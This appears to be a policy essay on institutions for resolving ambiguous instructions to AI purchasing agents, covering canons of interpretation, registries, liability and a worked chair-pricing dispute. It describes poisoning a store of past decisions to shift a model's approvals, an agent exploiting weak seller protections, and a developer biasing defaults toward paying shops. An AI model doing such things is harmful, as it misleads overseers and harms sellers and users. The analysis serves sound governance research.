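Critics of legal reasoning have long argued that its methods restrain judges less than they appear to. In 1950 the legal scholar Karl Llewellyn paired 28 canons of interpretation with 28 others that supported the opposite conclusions. Several of the strategies that He and colleagues tested conflict in the same way. Under "omitted case", the ban on automated purchases doesn't cover an order that a manager completes by hand, but under "broad" it might. A judge who wants a particular result can pick the canon that produces it, and the choice seems to matter, because imposing the narrow or broad strategy in the experiment often reversed the models' verdicts.

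Analogies are open to the same abuse. In *Buck v. Bell* (1927), Justice Oliver Wendell Holmes upheld the forced sterilisation of a young woman partly by comparing it with compulsory vaccination. According to Caputo, Sunstein thinks Holmes reasoned from a sweeping idea of public welfare and added the analogy afterwards. Sunstein blames the sweeping principle, but the analogy evidently did nothing to stop Holmes. Dworkin's theory is no safer from abuse, since he conceded that each judge develops a personal working conception of the law and decides partly by feel.

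Caputo suggests that AI could help restrain human judges by checking whether a decision plausibly extends earlier ones. He argues that a model would have no political outcome in mind. A model would still have leanings, though, since all five model judges in the 56-rule experiment tended to read rules broadly when not told how to read them, some more strongly than others. The check would also miss the cases that worry the critics most, in which precedent supports several answers and the judge picks the one he likes.

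A better safeguard is to choose the method before anyone knows whom it will favour. American commercial law does this by ranking evidence in a fixed order, from express terms down to trade custom. A company could similarly decide, before any order is in dispute, that lists in its purchasing policy are complete. This would prevent the agent, or whoever instructs it, from switching canons to suit each purchase. It wouldn't make the method neutral, and somebody would still have to interpret it because, as Hart observed, canons are themselves general rules and can't settle their own meaning.

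The record of past decisions also needs protection, because whoever controls it can influence the next decision without changing the rules. Yao and colleagues reversed a quarter of the decisions in a store of past cases. The model's approvals shifted toward the errors by about 18 percentage points when they chose the cases at random, and by about 40 points when they chose the cases that the search tool was most likely to retrieve.

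They then had a second model decide each past case again from its facts before the first model saw it. This removed most of the shift, leaving less than 10 points, but the second model made its own mistakes and sometimes changed decisions that had rested on a correct record. For the purchasing agent, an easier precaution is to restrict who can write to the record, so that the agent can't log its own guesses as company decisions.

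## What a gap-filling institution for AI agents would need

Canons and past decisions can make an agent more consistent in how it reads its instructions, but somebody has to choose the canons, keep a record of decisions and hear from people who think a reading was wrong. Courts and arbitrators do this for human contracts. In 2018 Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield left open whether AI would also need specialised legal institutions for "resolving ambiguity for robots".

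In their view, people trust the human institutions to be neutral and can work out roughly what those institutions will decide. For AI agents, these two conditions become seven requirements.

| Requirement | How human institutions meet it | What changes with AI agents |
|---|---|---|
| An answer before the agent acts | Lawyers predict what a court would decide | The agent may have only seconds |
| Public, recognised authority | Legislatures, courts, and arbitrators the parties agreed on | Company specifications settle many questions |
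| Neutrality | Judges don't hear cases in which they have a stake | One company may write the rule, interpret it and enforce it |
| Records and identity | Signatures, receipts, company registers | Many copies act, often with a user's login |
| Someone who bears the loss | Damages and insurance | The agent owns nothing |
| Revision after disputes | Appeals and new statutes | One correction, or one mistake, can reach every copy |
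| A way to choose among communities | Conflict-of-laws rules | One order may touch several countries within minutes |

### Answers that arrive in time

Courts mostly rule after the harm is done, but a few authorities rule in advance. An American taxpayer, for example, can ask the Internal Revenue Service how the law applies to a planned transaction, though the reply can take months. An AI purchasing agent needs an answer while the offer is still open. Its manager can't always supply one, because a manager has no authority over what a seller or a website's owner must accept.

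Kolt, Caputo and colleagues (2026), in *Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI*, suggest databases of each jurisdiction's law that an AI system could query as it works. Pierucci, Galisai and colleagues (2026), in *Institutional AI*, would put the rules in a public manifest that every agent can read. They borrow a grammar that Sue Crawford and Elinor Ostrom devised for human institutions, in which a full rule has five parts. A rule for the chair order might look like this:

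- *Who it governs*: purchasing agents
- *Force*: must not
- *Action*: place an order
- *Condition*: when the price is under a tenth of the usual price and the seller has not confirmed it
- *Or else*: lose ordering rights for seven days

One program watches the agents' visible actions for breaches, and another imposes penalties. In one version, an offending agent moves from active to warned, then fined, then suspended, and can return to active by behaving well.

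Agents can look up such a rule almost instantly. But the manifest is itself an incomplete contract, since it doesn't specify what counts as confirmation. Pierucci and colleagues concede that their approach moves the alignment problem from the design of agents to the design of institutions. They tested it on simulated markets in which pricing agents could collude. In those markets, everyone knows which conduct the rules are meant to stop, and the hard part is stopping it. The chair order also needs someone to decide what an unclear rule means.

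A language model could do that in seconds, and people could hear appeals. Suppose the model is wrong 5% of the time, while a human panel is wrong 1% of the time and costs $500 per case. Sending every question to the panel would be worth the money only if a mistake costs more than $12,500, because the panel lowers the chance of error by four percentage points. A party with a specific reason to think the model was wrong could reasonably appeal when a mistake would cost less than that.

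### Authority that people recognise

A quick answer is of little use if the losing side can ignore it. Kolt and colleagues want AI systems to follow the law, largely because of how it is made. In a democracy, voters can remove legislators and courts must usually give reasons, whereas AI companies write their specifications with little public input. They propose training and testing models to obey the rules that would bind a person doing the same work, even where those rules don't yet apply to software.

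Kolt and colleagues call law a lower bound for good conduct, but it gives little guidance for filling gaps. No statute settles whether the company would rather have a warranty or save $3,000. Some laws are also unjust. Kolt and colleagues think a well-aligned system should refuse to carry out laws that support slavery or genocide, but they also think systems that choose which laws to obey could endanger the rule of law.

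Arbitrators get their authority from the parties' consent. Arbel and Hoffman's suggestion that parties name the language model that will interpret their contract rests on the same basis. A workable clause would have to fix more than the model's name:

- the exact version, because developers update models
- the wording of the question, or who gets to write it
- the documents the model may read
- the number of times to ask, and how to combine the answers
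- what happens if the model is no longer available

The number of times the model is asked matters because rewording a question can change the verdict. If a model answers yes to 60% of the possible wordings, a single randomly chosen wording gives no 40% of the time, while a majority vote over 101 random wordings gives yes about 98% of the time. Voting makes the verdict predictable but no more likely to be right, and it doesn't help when the model is evenly split.

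Some contracts have lasted longer than the arbitrators they named. In 2009 the National Arbitration Forum stopped hearing American consumer disputes after Minnesota's attorney general accused it of hiding financial ties to the debt-collection industry. Courts then disagreed about whether to appoint a substitute in contracts that named the Forum. An AI model might be retired within a few years, so a ten-year lease that names a model as its judge should also name a successor or a person who can choose one.

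Naming the model in advance also means a party could test thousands of draft clauses against it, looking for one that seems harmless to the other side but that the model interprets in the drafter's favour. Keeping part of the question secret until a dispute arises would make this harder, but would also make the verdict harder to predict. The risk may be acceptable between two large companies with their own lawyers and models, but in a consumer contract the company would pick the model, write the question and do the testing.

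A choice-of-model clause binds only the people who agreed to it. In *Legal Infrastructure for Transformative AI Governance*, Hadfield (2026) argues for a public register of AI agents because private registers have the same limit. They can manage relations among their members but not with outsiders.

Internet domain names are a partial exception. Since 1999, anyone who registers a name in the most common domains, such as .com, has had to accept a standard procedure for trademark disputes. A trademark owner who never dealt with the registrant can file a complaint, and a panel usually decides within about two months. If the owner wins, the registrar transfers or cancels the name. Either side can still go to court. The procedure covers disputes between strangers because nobody can register such a name without accepting it. An online marketplace could impose a similar condition on buying agents,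 but no single organization controls access to every shop on the web.

### The developer as author, judge and trainer

The company that develops a model can do three jobs that legal systems try to separate. It writes the defaults in its specification, its model interprets them in each case, and it trains the model to comply.

There are good reasons for this arrangement. The developer can see how its model fails across millions of tasks and correct those failures sooner than a legislature could. Customers who dislike its defaults can switch to a competitor. Any other institution would need the developer's help anyway, because nobody else can retrain a proprietary model.

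The arrangement is much weaker when the developer has an interest in the answer. Suppose its model chooses "reliable" shops when the user hasn't named one, and the developer earns a fee from some shops. The developer decides what "reliable" means and trains the model to apply that meaning, so a default that sounds neutral can favor the shops that pay. Users who never see the rejected shops won't know they have a reason to leave.

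A model's interpretation can also apply on an unusual scale. A judge who misreads "as is" affects one case and perhaps some later ones. If a single model handled 30% of office purchases, its reading would apply to all of them at once, without anyone having argued the other side.

Training agents to follow a rule also deprives courts of test cases. Courts often learn that a rule is bad because somebody breaks it and then defends the breach. Agents trained never to buy goods sold "as is" would produce no such dispute, and dealers in used furniture would get fewer orders. Kolt and colleagues cite the philosopher Seth Lazar's related argument that one of law's strengths is that people can resist it.

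*Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) concludes that companies building AI agents should not own or operate the legal infrastructure that governs those agents, because of the conflict of interest and the lack of oversight. A less drastic option is that the developer could keep control of the defaults and the training, while an outside body would rule on complaints and the developer would have to adopt its rulings. That body would need to see the specification and the hidden instructions in use. Kolt and colleagues propose a right of access to both, with trade secrets removed where necessary.

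Hadfield and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, have proposed another way to divide the work, which they call a regulatory market. It has three steps:

1. The government sets an outcome, such as a maximum accident rate for self-driving cars.
2. It licenses several private regulators, which compete to turn that outcome into detailed technical requirements.
3. Each AI company must choose one of these regulators and stay in good standing with it.

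Companies might choose the most lenient regulator. TRUSTe, a business that certified websites' privacy practices, is a discouraging precedent. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (Chan, Wei and colleagues, 2025) reports that TRUSTe often skipped the checks it claimed to make, and that one study found the sites it certified were less trustworthy than others. Hadfield replies that a licensed regulator would lose its licence, and therefore its whole business, if it failed to achieve the outcome the government set. She thinks industry is probably no more likely to capture a licensed regulator than a public one, and perhaps less likely.

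Her reply depends on the government being able to measure the outcome. The government can count car accidents, but measuring how well gaps in instructions are filled is much harder, because often nobody knows what the right term was. It could count how often courts reverse a regulator's interpretations, but a regulator whose clients privately settled every dispute would have no reversals, even if its interpretations were bad.

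### Names and records

A seller who wants to complain about an AI agent first has to find out who is responsible for it. Companies register a name and an address for legal papers, so a claimant doesn't have to track down the shareholders. Hadfield wants something similar for AI agents. Early in 2026 she found no American registration system specific to AI, although China registers algorithms and chatbots.

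The July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face shows why a gap-filling institution would need a standard way to trace agents to the companies responsible for them. According to *Who Owns This Agent?* (2026), Hugging Face detected and contained the attack, but the traffic gave it no standard way to identify OpenAI as the company responsible. OpenAI had separately noticed odd activity in its own test, and the source became clear only when the two investigations connected. Human attackers are also hard to trace, but agents can act across many systems at machine speed even when nobody intends any harm.

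Chan and colleagues distinguish identity binding, which links an agent to a legal person, from an agent ID, which identifies one running instance of a system, with its own user, tools and history. A seller needs both, since copies of the same model may be buying for a thousand companies. An ID could also link an agent to any helpers it creates, which an ordinary login can't do across different services.

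The seller doesn't have to learn the company's name right away. A trusted intermediary could hold it and release it if someone brings a legal claim, much as internet providers identify customers in criminal investigations. Chan and colleagues warn that leaked records could still expose users and that attackers could use IDs to find valuable targets. They don't think every agent should have to identify its user.

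A register could be used to stop agents from trading as well as to identify people. Hadfield would require anyone who trades with an agent to check its registration, as employers check that an applicant may legally work. Revoking the registration would then work as an off-switch, because nobody could lawfully deal with the agent. This would give whoever keeps the register a lot of power. If a popular provider lost its registration by mistake, all its customers' orders would stop at once, so an appeal would have to be very fast.

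The institution also needs a reliable record of what happened. The provider usually keeps the agent's log now, and it may be a party to the dispute. Pierucci and colleagues propose a log that lets the system add entries but not change them. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) calls for attestations, which are claims about an agent that the other side can verify without trusting whoever made them. An attestation could establish which model placed an order and what its spending limit was, but not why the model chose a particular chair.

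### Who pays for a wrong guess

Existing law partly settles who is responsible for an agent's actions. A model statute from 1999, now in force in nearly every American state, recognises contracts that software makes without human review. In September 2026, a federal appeals court ruling on agents that enter protected websites put responsibility on whoever instructs the agent. A seller can therefore often hold the company that sent the agent responsible. It is much less clear when that company can recover its loss from the provider or the developer.

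Hadfield describes two ways to make agents accountable. A legislature could make the user or the model's developer strictly liable, meaning liable even if they weren't careless. Or it could make agents legal persons that can own property, sign contracts and be sued, as corporations can. She thinks personhood may become necessary if tracing every transaction back to a human proves too costly. An agent would then need enough assets or insurance to cover the losses it causes. For example, an uninsured agent with $1,000 that caused a $4,000 loss would leave its victim $3,000 short.

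The choice affects how many mistakes happen. Suppose a common flaw makes agents cancel the wrong order once in 1,000 purchases, at a cost of $4,000 each time, and a provider handles 100,000 purchases a year. The provider can fix the flaw for $50,000. Users can avoid the mistake only by checking every order, which costs them $5 per order.

| Who bears the loss | What that party does | Yearly cost |
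|---|---|---|
| Users | Accept an average loss of $4 to save a $5 check | $400,000 |
| The provider | Fixes the flaw | $50,000 |

Users who bear the loss behave sensibly, but the flaw stays. They could push the provider to fix it by moving to a competitor, although a mistake this rare is hard to notice before choosing a provider. This favours making the provider pay for flaws that all its customers share, but not for everything. If the manager knew that the desks were essential and gave the agent no hint, the company could have avoided the loss more easily than the provider.

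Chan and colleagues raise a similar concern about tools that undo an agent's actions. Users may supervise less if somebody else always pays for the repair, and developers may build weaker safeguards. They propose borrowing a remedy from insurance, either charging a premium or having the user pay the first part of each loss.

Penalties on agents can't replace compensation, because even a perfectly calibrated suspension pays nothing to the customer who lost out. In the system that Pierucci and colleagues describe, an agent obeys a rule when the sanction exceeds anything it could gain by breaking it, but this holds only if the monitor catches every breach. If the monitor catches one in five, the sanction for taking a hidden $2,000 rebate must exceed $10,000, and it must fall on the provider.

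### Corrections after a dispute

When a court settles the meaning of an unclear term, its published reasons also help later parties. Private arbitration is worse at this because the results are often confidential. A gap-filling institution that kept its rulings private would have to answer the same questions repeatedly.

If AI agents look up rulings as they work, they can all follow a new one the next morning without retraining. This makes correction unusually easy in one respect, but a bad ruling spreads just as fast. The institution should therefore date its rulings and normally apply them only to later orders, so that a company doesn't lose money for following an answer that was right at the time.

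The institution also has to learn about mistakes that nobody sues over. Chan and colleagues suggest that agents report incidents involving other agents, because a developer often can't see the harm its model does elsewhere. Some civil-society groups already collect reports about AI, but governments and companies don't have to respond to them. Letting agents file reports also risks large numbers of convincing false ones, perhaps from competitors. Tying each report to a legal identity would help limit these.

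Some mistakes can be undone. Chan and colleagues imagine two users whose agents trade on the condition that the deal will be reversed if an independent third party finds that one agent had hijacked the other. Merchants may resist such terms because possible cancellations make demand harder to predict. Governments could require reversals anyway, as American law does by letting people dispute fraudulent card payments.

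### Whose rules apply

Suppose the company is in Ohio, the provider in Ireland, the model's developer in California and the seller in Singapore. Human institutions use conflict-of-laws rules to decide which place's law applies. Businesses can usually choose the governing law in their contract, but in the European Union, for example, that choice generally can't take away protections that a consumer's home country makes mandatory.

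Kolt and colleagues list several candidates for the law an AI system should follow, including the law of the place where it operates, where its servers are, where its developer or user is, and where the people it affects live. They leave open who should choose among these candidates. The location of the servers seems the weakest candidate, because a provider could change which law governs a purchase by moving its servers.

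The choice of law should depend on whose interests are at stake. The company and its provider can choose the law for disputes between themselves, but they shouldn't be able to choose it for the seller, who never signed their contract. The law that governs a website should determine whether its owner may exclude automated buyers, unless that law is unjust.

Choosing which community's customs apply is harder when the communities have no borders. Furniture dealers may have different customs from office-supply firms in the same city, and no treaty determines which trade's customs apply to a chair. American commercial law ranks trade custom last among the kinds of evidence it considers, and following that ranking would settle many of these conflicts before anyone had to choose a community.

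An agent could also exploit differences between countries' laws on mistake. Human buyers rarely compare these laws before ordering chairs, but an agent told to minimise cost could do so in seconds and buy wherever sellers have the least protection. Applying the law of the seller's country wouldn't prevent this, so the institution would also need a rule against choosing a seller in order to exploit its mistakes.

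### Whether courts are enough

Much of what an institution would need already exists in some form, and this is the main argument against building a new one.

| Requirement | In use today | Proposed |
|---|---|---|
| Early answers | Legal advice, developers' specifications | A shared source of rulings that agents can query |
| Authority | Courts, arbitration | Choice-of-model clauses, models trained to follow law |
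| Neutrality | Judges and arbitrators | Licensed private regulators, outside review of developers' defaults |
| Records and identity | Logins, payment accounts, providers' logs | Registration and IDs for agents |
| Loss | Contract, tort and agency law | Strict liability by statute, legal personhood |
| Revision | Appeals, model updates, voluntary incident reports | Reports that somebody must act on |
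| Choice of community | Conflict-of-laws rules | Agents that work out the applicable law themselves |

Courts have dealt with new kinds of trader before, including corporations and automated trading systems. The Singapore court decided *Quoine v B2C2* using ordinary contract law, although many lawyers would have preferred a different answer. Liability gives providers a reason to prevent mistakes without anyone having to predict which mistakes will matter. Developers can revise a specification within weeks, while a new tribunal might take so long to write its procedures that the agents they cover are no longer in use.

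A specialised institution might also make agents' answers too similar. American states can try different rules and copy the ones that work, and one arbitrator's odd ruling does limited damage. A single source that every agent consulted would remove that variety. Large AI companies would probably have the most staff to send to the institution's meetings and the best data to present there. Kolt and colleagues warn of circularity if AI systems help write and interpret the law that governs them.

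These objections are strong for large disputes between identifiable companies, which can already sue each other, but weaker for small losses. If an agent buys two of the mispriced chairs, the seller loses about $277, far less than a lawyer would charge. Existing remedies such as small-claims courts could handle that amount, but they need a defendant with a name and address. Liability has the same weakness, because it doesn't deter people the victim can't find.

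Identification and reliable records are therefore the best place to begin, because courts need them whether or not anybody creates a new tribunal. *Law at the Speed of AI* argues that governments could register agents by extending their digital identity laws. The next priority would be outside review of developers' defaults, where the conflict of interest is greatest and ordinary lawsuits are least likely. The case for a general tribunal for ambiguous instructions is weaker at present, because many ambiguities affect only the principal, who can settle them by answering the agent's question.

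### A dispute over the $1.40 chairs

The pricing error does involve an outsider. Suppose it appears on a marketplace that admits only registered buying agents, where every seller and every agent's principal has accepted a common disputes procedure. The purchasing agent finds the $1.40 listing for a chair that normally costs $140. The published rules require it to treat a price under a tenth of the usual one as a mistake until the seller confirms the price. The agent asks the seller, whose software looks up the price in the same faulty database and immediately replies that it is correct. The agent orders 200 chairs for $280, and the warehouse ships them.

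On Thursday the seller's bookkeeper notices the price. The seller gives the agent's ID to the registry, which forwards a claim for $27,720 to the company and the provider. A copy of the log, held by a third party, shows the agent's question, the reply and a note in which the agent wrote that the price probably had a misplaced decimal point.

The company argues that its agent did what the rule required. The seller answers that nobody confirmed anything, since a program had only repeated the error. The rule has a gap because it doesn't say whether an automatic reply counts as confirmation. A language model reads "confirm" literally and issues a provisional ruling for the company within the hour.

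The seller pays $500 to appeal. Three human panel members reverse the ruling because the rule exists to give a seller a real chance to catch a mistake, and a reply drawn from the faulty database did not give the seller that chance. They also rely on the agent's note, which shows that the agent still had reason to doubt the price. The company may return the chairs at the seller's expense or keep them at $140 each. The manager's ceiling was $150 and the chairs are already in the building, so the company keeps them, pays the remaining $27,720 and meets Friday's deadline.

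The provider owes nothing, because its agent followed the published rule as it stood. If the agent had skipped the question, the provider would have had to pay the cost of the dispute. The seller bears the $500, because its database and software caused the problem. The panel then publishes a clarification that a confirmation must come from a person or from a check against a source other than the listing. Agents on the marketplace apply the clarification from the next morning.

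If the seller had listed the chairs only on its own website, none of this would apply. The seller would have to identify the company from the payment and delivery address and then sue, and the outcome could depend on whether the court followed *Quoine*.
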